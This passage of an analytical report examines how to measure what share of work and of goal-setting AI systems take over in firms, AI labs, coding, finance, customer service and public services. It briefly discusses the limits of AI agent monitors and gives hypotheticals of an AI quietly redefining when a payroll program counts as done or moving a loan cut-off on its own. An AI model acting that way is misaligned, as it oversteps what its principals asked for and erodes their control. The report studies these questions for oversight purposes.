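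By their account, an entity needs the right to choose, the ability to change its goals when they fail, and a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. It also needs enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and parts that don't work against one another. The sensing step matters for the broad reading of end-setting because if the insurer's directors learn about their customers only through AI summaries that leave out complaints, they may never ask whether the company should treat people differently.

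Voting power in a committee always adds up to 100%, so whatever the directors lose, the AI gains. Control in Chin and colleagues' sense has no fixed total, so people can lose it without anyone gaining it. Their example is courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence. A court that can no longer work through its cases has lost some of its ability to pursue justice, but no AI system now decides what the court is for. The end-setting share should therefore distinguish between goals that people set, goals that AI systems set, and goals that nobody effectively sets. Calculating AI's share by subtracting the human share from 100% will overstate AI's role.

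Chin and colleagues are willing to treat an AI system as an entity if its behavior is sufficiently goal-directed, whether or not it is conscious. Measuring the end-setting share doesn't require deciding whether a system is conscious or goal-directed, because a shortlist can determine a company's direction whether the software that produced it pursues goals or only sorts products by expected revenue.

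### Why autonomy scales don't measure this

Existing scales of autonomy don't show whether a system sets its own ends. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single scale with separate ones for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The four functions are close to the parts of a decision listed earlier, but the scales apply to whatever job the system already has, so the self-driving car could be fully automatic in all four and still leave the destination to its passenger.

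Recent scales for AI agents mostly work the same way. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the top level, the agent plans and does everything, and the user can only monitor it or switch it off. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) also has five levels. At level 4, agents carry out open-ended work without supervision, but towards goals that people define and within fixed limits. These scales help organisations decide how closely to watch a system and who is accountable for it. Both decisions depend largely on what the system can do before somebody steps in.

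Two papers are partial exceptions. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) separately considers the authority to start tasks and to change how people and AI work together. Starting a task can amount to raising a question, which counts as setting an end on the broad reading. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, includes a scale with a middle level at which people and AI coordinate goals as well as tasks.

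An AI system's level of autonomy can be a misleading proxy for its influence over ends. A coding agent that works alone for a week on a specified program ranks high on these autonomy scales but may set no ends. A chatbot that only answers questions ranks near the bottom, but if a minister asks it what her department's priorities should be and adopts the answer, it has shaped the ends of thousands of people's work.

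### Empowering and disempowering use

Adoption figures have a similar weakness, because they don't distinguish uses of AI that give people more control over their lives from uses that give them less. The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of programmers who all use AI to write all of their code. They may have lost nothing important, and many would say the AI is doing valuable work for them. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) also separate using AI from delegating agency to it. They say people remain sovereign if they keep responsibility for goals, limits, exceptions and the final override, but they acknowledge that their data don't measure delegation directly.

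The objection is right about adoption, and it also applies to the end-setting share. The manager with the stronger AI lost most of her real authority, but her gain was 50% larger. If people are glad to let an AI system choose among goals they care little about, a higher share doesn't harm them.

The post suggests looking for other signs, such as whether people can predict what a system will do, whether they say they feel disempowered, and whether they notice planted errors when they approve its work. Planted errors test attention, so a manager could notice them and still have no influence over which goals she is asked to consider. A broader remedy is to ask whether the people affected by each outcome could reverse it and whether they would endorse it.

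The programmers pass both questions if they can still rewrite the code and are happy with it. Someone who spends every evening on an AI-curated feed and regrets it fails the endorsement question, though they can close the app at any time. A city that disbands its planning department because residents prefer the AI's plans passes the endorsement question but may fail the reversibility question. Adoption figures would count all three as heavy use, so the two questions add information.

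Reversibility matters even while everyone is satisfied, because interests that overlap now may diverge. Suppose the chance that the stronger AI's proposal matches the manager's own choice falls from 90% to 50%. If she doesn't notice and keeps investigating as rarely as before, her expected gain drops from 90.5 to 54.5, less than with the weaker AI. If she notices and can still investigate at the old cost, her expected gain recovers to 62.5.

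But she may not be able to. Boudreaux points out that people who depend on AI may lose the skills they would need to take over again, and that removing systems from many decisions at once would be costly and complex. Anyone with a formal veto can therefore too easily answer yes when asked "Could you reverse this?" It is better to ask how long a reversal would take, what it would cost and who would do the work, and then to try it on a small scale. For example, the city could have people draw up one district's plan every year.

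Endorsement is harder to test, because AI can influence it. Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before he consults a model, since he expects to accept whatever it gives him. People also judge an outcome against the alternatives they know. If the AI shortlists flood and cyber insurance, director C votes for flood and will say she endorses it over cyber. But she and B would both prefer pet insurance if they were shown it.

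Showing people the excluded options is usually a good correction, but it doesn't work here because each of the three products would lose a majority vote to another. Whichever product was chosen, a majority would reject it once somebody pointed out the one they preferred. The directors can still give a stable answer about whether they endorse how the shortlist was made, including who wrote it and whether they could add to it.

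The answers also depend on who is asked. An insurer's directors may endorse a decision to stop insuring flood-prone towns and be able to reverse it at their next meeting, while the towns' residents may oppose it and have no way to reverse it. Even if everyone affected endorsed the decision and could reverse it, the AI might still have chosen the goal. Endorsement and reversibility should therefore be reported beside the end-setting share, without lowering it. If an AI system set 10% of an insurer's goals, for example, the share would stay at 10% even if the directors could reverse half of those goals within a year and the customers endorsed a third.

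## Estimating how much end-setting AI systems do

An organisation can estimate its end-setting share by keeping a record of its decisions about goals. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a level of goals and list the decisions that fix them. Include goals from earlier years that still direct this year's work.
2. For each decision, record who raised the question, who proposed the option that won, who ranked the options, who made the choice, and who could overrule it.
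3. Weight each decision by the pay or other spending it governs during the year, counting each dollar once.
4. For each part of the decision, add up the dollars governed by decisions in which an AI system did that part, and divide by the total.

This gives one share for each part. Averaging them would be a mistake, because an office where AI proposes all the goals and chooses none of them would get the same score as one where AI proposes half the goals and also chooses them.

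Suppose an insurance office spends $10 million a year, which makes it much larger than the 15-person office described earlier. Twenty decisions set the goals for that spending:

| Decision | Spending it governs | Who proposed the adopted option | Who chose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep insuring flood-prone towns | $4 million | A director | The board |
| Pay doubtful claims quickly | $2 million | AI | The claims director |
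| Offer advice in person to older customers | $0.9 million | AI | The head of service |
| Settle complaints from new customers first | $0.1 million | AI | AI, without review |
| Sixteen other decisions | $3 million | Staff | Managers |

AI proposed the adopted option in decisions that govern $3 million, so its share by origin is 30%. It made the final choice in a decision that governs $0.1 million, so its share by final choice is 1%. People can overrule it on all 20 decisions, so its share of irrevocable authority is 0%. Counting decisions instead of dollars would give 15% by origin and 5% by final choice.

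Hours are a good weight for AI's share of production but a poor one for its share of end-setting, because a board can take a minute to set a goal that governs a year's work. Suppose the staff spend 200 hours a year on the 20 decisions and the AI system runs for 2 hours. AI's share of the time is 1%, regardless of what it proposed. If the office then has the system simulate every option overnight, its running time might rise to 300 hours and its share to 60%, even if nobody's influence over the goals has changed.

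Weighting by dollars lets a few large decisions dominate the result. If the director got the flood proposal from a chatbot, AI's share by origin is 70% instead of 30%. An office with limited time should therefore check the largest decisions first. It should also record when people changed an AI proposal before adopting it. If the claims director substantially rewrote the policy on doubtful claims, the office should report AI's share by origin both with that decision (30%) and without it (10%).

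### Tests of real authority

The office's records show that the claims director chose the claims policy, but finding out whether she would have chosen it without the AI's proposal requires a test.

**Override rates.** The simplest test is to count how often people reject what the AI proposes, but a low rate is ambiguous. Suppose one manager examines every proposal and disagrees with 4% of them. Another would disagree with 40% if she examined them all, but she examines only one in ten. Both managers reject 4% of proposals. The first has kept her authority, while the second lets through another 36% that she would have rejected if she had examined them.

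The same problem affects automated checks. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that a monitoring system at Anthropic blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions its AI agents made in August 2026. The rate could be that low because the agents hardly ever did anything wrong or because the monitor missed most of what they did wrong.

People can approve an AI system's proposals in advance and still keep control. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

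**Altered recommendations.** A better test changes the AI's advice at random and checks whether people's choices change with it. The office would ask its managers to consent to a few months in which the software sometimes swaps its first and second recommendations. Both options have to be acceptable, and someone has to tell the manager about a swap before the decision takes effect.

Suppose managers adopt the AI's true first choice 80% of the time when the software recommends it, and 30% of the time when the software recommends the other option. If nobody picks an option because the software ranked it lower, the recommendation determines about half of the decisions. Managers who know about the test will probably be more careful than usual, so the real influence may be greater. With ten decisions in each group, the margin of error is about 38 percentage points, too large for a single office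 to learn much, so several organisations would have to pool their results.

Experiments with similar designs have found strong effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of scans when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

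*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that comes closer to business strategy. Some of the 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants who took part had to recommend which of a company's brands to focus on for growth. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Consultants without AI gave the right answer 84.5% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than those with GPT-4.

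Both experiments test judgements about means, since the radiologists all wanted an accurate diagnosis and the consultants all wanted growth. People may hold their views about what an organisation is for more firmly, or they may defer more because no result can prove them wrong. These rates therefore can't be used to measure authority over ends, although the same experimental designs would work for measuring it.

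In a blind test, managers write down their choice before they see the AI's advice. Suppose their initial choice matches the advice in 70 of 100 decisions, and they switch to the AI's option in 18 of the other 30 after seeing it. The final choice then matches the advice in 88 decisions, but the advice changed the result in only 18.

Writing down a choice first may make people reluctant to abandon it, which would make the advice look less influential than it normally is. An office can avoid this by randomly choosing which managers see the advice and comparing the two groups' decisions. In both designs, managers who decide without the advice have to come up with their own options. If they choose from a list the AI wrote, the test doesn't measure the AI's control over which options they consider.

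**Removal.** The office can also switch the system off for a while. If the managers then reach the same goals more slowly, the AI was supplying labour. If they choose different goals, it was influencing ends. The test should last at least one planning cycle, because in a shorter one people would carry on with goals the AI had already shaped. It also has to cover every AI system, or staff will take their questions to another chatbot.

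Removing an AI system also tests whether people could take over its work again. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess this, and note that taking over requires keeping human expertise and institutional knowledge. A successful quarter without AI can still be misleading if the managers learned the work before the system arrived, because their successors may not be able to do it.

Planted errors, which test whether overseers are paying attention, take fewer resources than any of these experiments. But according to a reply to *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, they catch mainly the failures the tester expected. They can also miss overseers who notice a problem but don't act on it, for example because they worry about liability.

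### Who decides in coding sessions

The closest existing data on who decides what come from software work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The model classified each decision as planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) or execution (such as which files to change), and attributed it to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

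Claude's 30% share of planning is not its share of end-setting, because choosing an approach is usually a decision about means, and so is much of deciding "what to do" once someone has asked for a working program. Deciding what counts as done comes closer to setting an end. If Claude counts a payroll program as finished once it pays people on time, whether or not it pays them the correct amount, Claude has changed what the program is for.

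The figures also don't separate proposing from choosing. When Claude suggests three approaches and the user picks one, the model attributing the decision has to credit either Claude or the user. This may happen often. In Anthropic's autonomy study, 35% of the stops that Claude Code initiated were to offer the user a choice of approaches. A user can therefore make most of the planning decisions by choosing among options that Claude proposed.

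Anthropic's averages also give every session equal weight. Suppose Claude makes 20% of the planning decisions in nine sessions worth $50 each, and 90% in a tenth session worth $5,000. Claude's average share is 27%, but weighted by value it is 84%. Anthropic already estimates what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, so it could publish the weighted figure.

People can hand over more work without giving up more control. A prompt from an expert in the subject leads to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with about 5 for a novice, partly because experts give more precise instructions. But Claude takes the most actions per prompt, about 16, in sessions where it makes over 80% of the planning decisions. So we can't tell from the number of actions whether a user gave a detailed order or left the planning to Claude.

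Anthropic's autonomy study examined nearly a million actions that agents took through its API and found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, while 0.8% appeared irreversible. These percentages count every action equally, whether it corrects a typo or approves a loan. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), and complex tasks probably involve more money. A human in the loop could step in, but may not have had any say in the goal. When users interrupt Claude Code, only 5% of the interruptions are to change the requirements.

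### Who sets the goals of AI research

AI companies publish unusually detailed figures on how they use AI in their own research. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates each kind of work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, so the models doing the rating may share errors with the systems they rate.

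"Leads" here means AL4, where Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The 26% therefore measures production. The person who writes the prompt still supplies the goal, at least formally.

AI would identify the problem and decide what work to do only at AL5, and Anthropic rated none of the work it measured that high. The end-setting share could still be above zero, because AL5 also requires AI to develop, test and deploy the solution without human involvement. If Claude suggested a research project and a manager approved it, the work would be rated below AL5 even though the goal came from Claude. The records behind the index might show how often this happens, since people discuss new projects on Slack.

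OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. This leaves open who proposes the options that people choose from. The claim also matches what OpenAI wants to be true. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*, the company's leaders wrote that deciding what is worth doing will be a key long-term role for people.

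OpenAI also sorted its coding agents' output by type of work, using a list from Epoch AI that includes a category for deciding what to work on and where to allocate resources. High-level planning accounted for a minimal fraction of the agents' tokens, but token counts, like hours, don't measure how much a decision affects. The instruction "Drop the vision project and move its computers to robotics" is ten words long, and it could redirect a year of work by a large team. Reading the few planning conversations and tracing what came of each would be far more informative.

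OpenAI has asked its researchers where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. A Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), summarises their answers. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all of the main ideas. Pre-training researchers said they had developed some solutions with the company's coding agent, Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

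This is the only evidence here about the origin of decisions, which organisations rarely record. It is weak because people tend to remember an idea as their own once they have worked on it for months. Many of the ideas are presumably also means to a goal somebody had already chosen, such as building a model that reasons better.

Over the same period, the agents took on much more of the work. In its November update, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. So far, then, AI is doing a larger share of the work at OpenAI but has not visibly taken on more of the goal-setting. But seven months is a short time to test the gradual disempowerment argument, and the company has not measured goal-setting in a way that would detect a small shift.

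Improving AI advice is also a reason to expect such a shift. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as summarized by gentic.news, compares people's and models' choices of the next step in research sessions. The best model's choice beat the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The next step in a project is a means rather than an end, and the comparison doesn't measure how often people follow the model's advice. But in Aghion and Tirole's economic model, people investigate less as the advice they get improves. If researchers do the same, real authority will move to AI without any change in the rules.

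### Strategy in firms and values in private life

TechInformed reports that in the Census Bureau's 2026 survey supplement, 45% of firms that use AI in at least one business function said they use it in strategy and business development. About 18% of firms use AI in any function, so that is roughly 8% of all firms.

A firm could give this answer because AI formats slides for its strategy meeting or because AI chose which market the firm entered. The question also combines strategy with business development, which includes finding new customers. The 8% is therefore closer to an upper bound on the share of firms where AI has influenced strategy, though managers may not know when their staff took ideas from a chatbot.

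Consumers' private decisions about what to buy also affect the economy's ends. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues used language models to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They classed the risk to value judgements as severe if the person systematically left moral questions to the AI, and the risk to actions as severe if the person left many personal decisions to it.

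Severe risks to people's beliefs were the most common, at 0.076% of conversations. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower but still above one in 10,000. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a person regretting a message Claude had written for them. They found distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and no distorted value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to mention it.

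Rates this low are also sensitive to classifier errors. If the classifier wrongly labelled one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The researchers found that over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that figure would count a moderate case rated "severe" as agreement.

The rate also varies widely by subject. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of the total. Choosing a partner or career affects far more of a person's life than fixing software, so weighting conversations by their effect on people's lives would raise the average. The weighted figure still wouldn't measure end-setting exactly, because the study measures distortion. Someone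 who asks Claude which charity to support and gladly follows the answer has let AI shape an end without necessarily acting against their own values.

The study also shows a difficulty with using endorsement as a test. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risks received more approval than average. People may like an answer when they read it but regret it later, so researchers should ask them again after they have seen the consequences.

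### What a survey should ask

No representative survey of decision rights covers AI, and organisations rarely record where a proposal came from. Board minutes usually list the proposals and the result, but not whether a manager or a chatbot wrote the first draft.

Surveys of management offer a good model. The US Census Bureau's Management and Organizational Practices Survey asks manufacturing plants whether the plant or headquarters makes decisions on matters such as hiring, prices and new products. It also asks how much a plant can spend on equipment without headquarters' approval. The World Management Survey asks plant managers similar questions in interviews. Both treat authority as something that can sit in different places within a firm, so researchers could add AI systems to the list of places:

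| Question | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Which three goals now in force direct the most spending, and how much does each direct? | The weights |
| Who first proposed each goal: a manager, another employee, an outside adviser or an AI system? | Origin |
| Who wrote the list of options, and did you consider any that were not on it? | Agenda control |
| Who made the final choice? If it was an AI system, did a person review the choice before it took effect? | Final choice |
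| How much can an AI system commit without a person's prior approval? | The limit of its delegated authority |
| Of the last ten goals that an AI system proposed, how many did people change or reject? | Override rate |
| If you had to set next year's goals without AI, who would do it and how long would it take? | Ability to take over again |

The question about origin should include a "don't know" option. If the insurance office's board can't say where the flood proposal came from, AI's share by origin could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and researchers should report that range. They should also ask whoever drafted the proposal, and let that person answer anonymously.

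Asking only about the three largest goals would save time but could bias the result. In the insurance office, those three account for $6.9 million, and AI proposed two of them, worth $2.9 million. AI's share by origin is therefore 42%, compared with 30% for all 20 decisions. Adding a few randomly chosen smaller decisions would correct this bias on average.

Organisations could also keep better records without waiting for a survey. Most large companies require someone to sign off on budgets and new projects. The sign-off form could include one line for who proposed the option and another for any alternatives that an AI system left out or ranked lower. Filling these in would take a minute per decision. The person filling in the form may not know about the omitted alternatives, so the company should also keep the AI's original list.

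## How the measurement changes from one kind of work to another

The two shares can be estimated more precisely for some kinds of work than for others. It helps if the output can be counted, the AI's actions are logged, pay reflects what the work is worth, and it is clear who sets the goals. Official statistics don't help much with the logging. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Productivity and Super Intelligence* that its productivity data capture AI only implicitly, through a measure of the software firms use in production.

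### Software

Software is the best-recorded kind of work, because developers' tools log every change to the code and companies can label the changes an AI system wrote. But the published shares count different things. In *Cloud Next '26*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), says that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. He does not say whether that is a share of lines, files or changes.

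Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines the company merged into production code in May 2026. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic can't trace every line, and some of the remaining lines came from ordinary software rather than people.

By September, Claude was writing over 90% of "contributions" to the codebase, according to a stock-market filing described in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. But the filing doesn't define a contribution, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, so the rise from 80% to 90% may partly reflect a new definition. A similar problem arose when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI was writing 90% of the company's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that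 this was true of a minority of teams, and that the company-wide average was more like 50% of merged lines.

Anthropic's figures for the volume of code are harder to reconcile. It reported that the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The filing gives an average of more than 45 times as much for the third quarter. If both figures measured the same thing, output per engineer would have grown more than fivefold in one quarter. A few engineers running many agents could raise the average without changing the typical engineer's output, and the two figures may cover different code.

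The filing can also be used to estimate AI's share by payment. In April 2026, the value of Anthropic's own use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, overtook its monthly personnel expenses, excluding stock-based pay. That puts the payment share at about 50%. The value of this use grew more than 250-fold between January and September, but the amount of work the company did can't have grown that much.

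Pichai has since called the 75% figure "like meaningless" because AI now influences all the code that Google's engineers touch, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He now cites results instead. In the four weeks after Google introduced Argon, its newest model, engineers submitted 30% more changes and reversed a third fewer, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. These are better measures, but four weeks of data with no comparison group can't show how much of the improvement came from AI.

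#### From code to finished software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (sets of changes that developers submit for review). By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and the average active developer submitted 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the baseline of 21.2.

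Some of that increase would have happened anyway. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46. If working hours stayed the same, the work would have taken 46% more hours without AI, so AI's net part is 0.46 ÷ 1.46, or 32%. That is about a third of the 90% implied by the label. A stricter method gives a multiple of about 1.14 and a net part of 12%, though He and colleagues argue that it understates a gain that grows with use.

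These calculations treat a pull request as a fixed amount of work. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of new features and bug fixes also grew faster than the total. He and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows how much the extra code was worth.

AI also took over much of the code review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on about 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. A company that records only who wrote the code will miss this change. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure wouldn't detect code that works but is hard to maintain.

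When people do review AI-generated code, they can take longer than they would with human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. Calculating the net count requires subtracting that time.

The gap between code and finished products is larger still. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Commits, which are saved bundles of changes, rose by up to 180%, but releases of finished versions rose by only 30%. The last column below shows what AI's net part would be if each output were the right measure of work and hours stayed the same:

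| Output | Multiple after adopting all the tools | AI's implied net part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 | 94% |
| Commits | 2.8 | 64% |
| Pull requests | 2.5 | 60% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 | 33% |
| Releases | 1.3 | 23% |

People still have to review the code, fit it together and decide when it is ready, so a large increase in new code mostly waits for them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which makes these human steps strong bottlenecks. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in total use of new apps. Their data exclude software that companies write for internal use, where the pattern could be different.

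The share of code lines that AI writes can overstate its share of a developer's work. Suppose a developer used to spend 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the rest on planning, testing and meetings. If AI now writes 90% of the lines, AI does at most about 10.8 hours of the old week's work, or 27%, assuming every line took equally long. AI may also write 300 lines where a person would have written 100, which raises its share of the lines but not its share of the work.

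Independent data show a similar gap. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a classifier that searched over 30 million commits for AI-generated functions, or small units of code. It attributed 29% of US Python functions to AI, but the estimated increase in developers' output was only 3.6%.

Some of the code AI writes does work that nobody would have paid for. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic. The supervising engineer estimated that they would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so those four years don't belong in the main count.

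### Trading and credit

Financial firms record every trade and loan decision, so the output is easy to count, but deciding which systems qualify as AI is harder. Automated systems have executed trades for decades, often by following rules an engineer wrote, such as splitting a large order into small ones over the day. Systems that only follow such rules don't meet the requirement that AI must have learned its task from data. A credit score fitted to past borrowers' repayments does, even if a bank has used it since the 1990s. An estimate for finance should report these older scores separately.

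The value of trades is a poor weight for either share. A $10 million order doesn't take a human dealer a thousand times as long as a $10,000 one, and the dealer's client usually decides what the trade is for.

EU reporting rules that took effect in 2018 come closer to separating execution from choice. For each trade, investment firms report in separate fields which person or algorithm made the investment decision and which was responsible for executing the trade. The decision field still doesn't identify who set the goal, since an algorithm that picks one company's shares over another's is usually pursuing a balance of risk and return that a client or fund manager chose.

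Lending shows where the boundary lies. Suppose a lender earns $300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $5,700 on one that defaults. If *p* is the chance of default, the expected profit is

300 × (1 − *p*) − 5,700 × *p* = 300 − 6,000*p*

The expected profit on a loan is positive as long as *p*, the applicant's probability of default, is below 5%. A system that rejects everyone above 5% is applying a rule that follows from the goal of maximising profit. A lender that also wants to serve poorer towns might accept applicants up to 7% and lose as much as $120 per loan on average. Choosing between those goals is a choice of ends, so a system that moved the cut-off by itself to win market share would be setting an end.

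Regulators' figures on AI in finance count uses rather than decisions. A 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% used AI. Of the uses they reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. A system that decides a million loan applications counts as one use, as does one that sorts an office's post, so the 55% and 2% don't show what share of decisions is automated.

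The 2% is also a poor guide to who actually decides, because a loan officer may simply follow the score. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. To apply that test, researchers would need to know how often loan officers depart from the score, and whether they examine the applications on which they follow it.

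Pay is a weak guide to the value of work in parts of finance. A trader's bonus depends partly on how much of the bank's capital the trader manages, so high hourly pay can reflect the amount of capital as well as the work.

### Customer service

Chat systems log every conversation, including those that don't solve the customer's problem. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna equated this with the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25% and that customers resolved their issues in less than 2 minutes, down from 11.

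Multiplying the number of chats by the 11 minutes customers spent on each would overstate AI's work almost fourfold, because the 11 minutes can't all be working time. If they were, 2.3 million chats would take about 420,000 hours, a month's work for some 2,600 people rather than 700. The figure of 700 is consistent with 11-minute chats if each person handled about four at once, or if customers spent much of the time waiting.

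In 2025, Klarna started recruiting human agents again, after its chief executive said that too much focus on cost had lowered quality. A count of chats would not have shown the lower quality, and a count of "resolved" cases may not have either, depending on how "resolved" was defined.

For example, a hypothetical company sends 1,000 customer cases to an AI assistant, which passes 300 of them to staff. Of the other 700 customers, 120 contact the company again about the same problem within a week, and 80 give up mid-chat and never return.

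| What counts as resolved by AI | Cases | AI's share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI answered first | 1,000 | 100% |
| AI did not pass the case to staff | 700 | 70% |
| The customer also did not return within a week | 580 | 58% |
| The customer also did not give up mid-chat | 500 | 50% |

Weighting by time lowers the share further, because AI tends to finish the easier cases. If the 500 resolved cases would have taken staff 4 minutes each and the other 500 12 minutes each, AI did 2,000 of the 8,000 minutes of work, or 25%. The best record would therefore include transfers, repeat contacts and the usual staff time for each type of problem.

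Wage weighting also requires choosing which country's wages to count, because many companies buy customer service from contractors in countries with lower pay. If AI replaces those contractors, the total wages paid fall in their country, not in the company's home country. A study of one country should count only the work that people there were paid to do.

### Government decisions and health care

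Few public bodies publish comparable records of what AI decides and how often people overrule it. Gondauri and Batiashvili note that harmonised data on tasks delegated to AI and on human overrides are not yet available globally, so the best evidence comes from individual cases.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the best documented cases. From 2015 to 2019, the welfare agency compared people's benefits with their tax records. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and demanded money back if the averages were too high for the benefits they had received. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year of work, and correctly claimed benefits in the other half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight.

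Before the scheme, staff checked such cases, for example by asking employers for records. The agency removed much of that review and left people to disprove the debts. The government was legally responsible throughout. In 2019 it conceded in court that averaging alone could not establish a debt, and it later repaid more than A$700 million.

Robodebt doesn't count as AI because averaging is a fixed rule, but a learned system in its place would raise the same measurement problem. The scheme let the agency pursue far more cases than its staff could have checked. It therefore appears to have done a huge amount of work if that work is valued by the hours staff would have needed, even though many of the debts were wrong. The national accounts wouldn't correct this error, because most government services have no market price and statisticians usually adopt the convention that they are worth what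 they cost to provide, including staff pay.

People also set the scheme's goals. Politicians wanted savings, and whoever approved the averaging rule accepted that some people would have to pay money they didn't owe. If a learned system had set the balance between savings and false debt claims, it would have made that choice in their place.

In health care, the result can depend on what is counted. In 2023, Kristina Lång and colleagues published early results from a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 80,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, AI scored each scan for risk, and the riskiest scans went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The groups were almost equal in size, but radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the control group. They found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it.

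AI replaced 44% of the readings but didn't complete the work for any patient, because at least one radiologist read every scan and decided whether to call the woman back. Counting by reading is better for measuring the production share, because the trial saved the hours those readings would have taken. Counting by patient is better for showing who was responsible, since radiologists still made the decisions. It doesn't show how independent their judgement was, and in the experiment on automation bias described earlier, even experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions.

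Goal-setting in this case meant making decisions such as which women to invite for screening and how many false alarms to accept for each cancer found. A radiologist reading a scan doesn't make those decisions, and neither did the AI. Pay is an imperfect measure of value here too, because governments and insurers often set the fees.

### Physical and unpaid work

In manual trades, AI often gives advice and a person does the work. Iscenko and colleagues found that car technicians and industrial mechanics used Google's AI to interpret test results, trace wiring faults and inspect machines for wear. They used images and video more than twice as much as the average for work. But nearly a third of heavily physical occupations showed no AI use.

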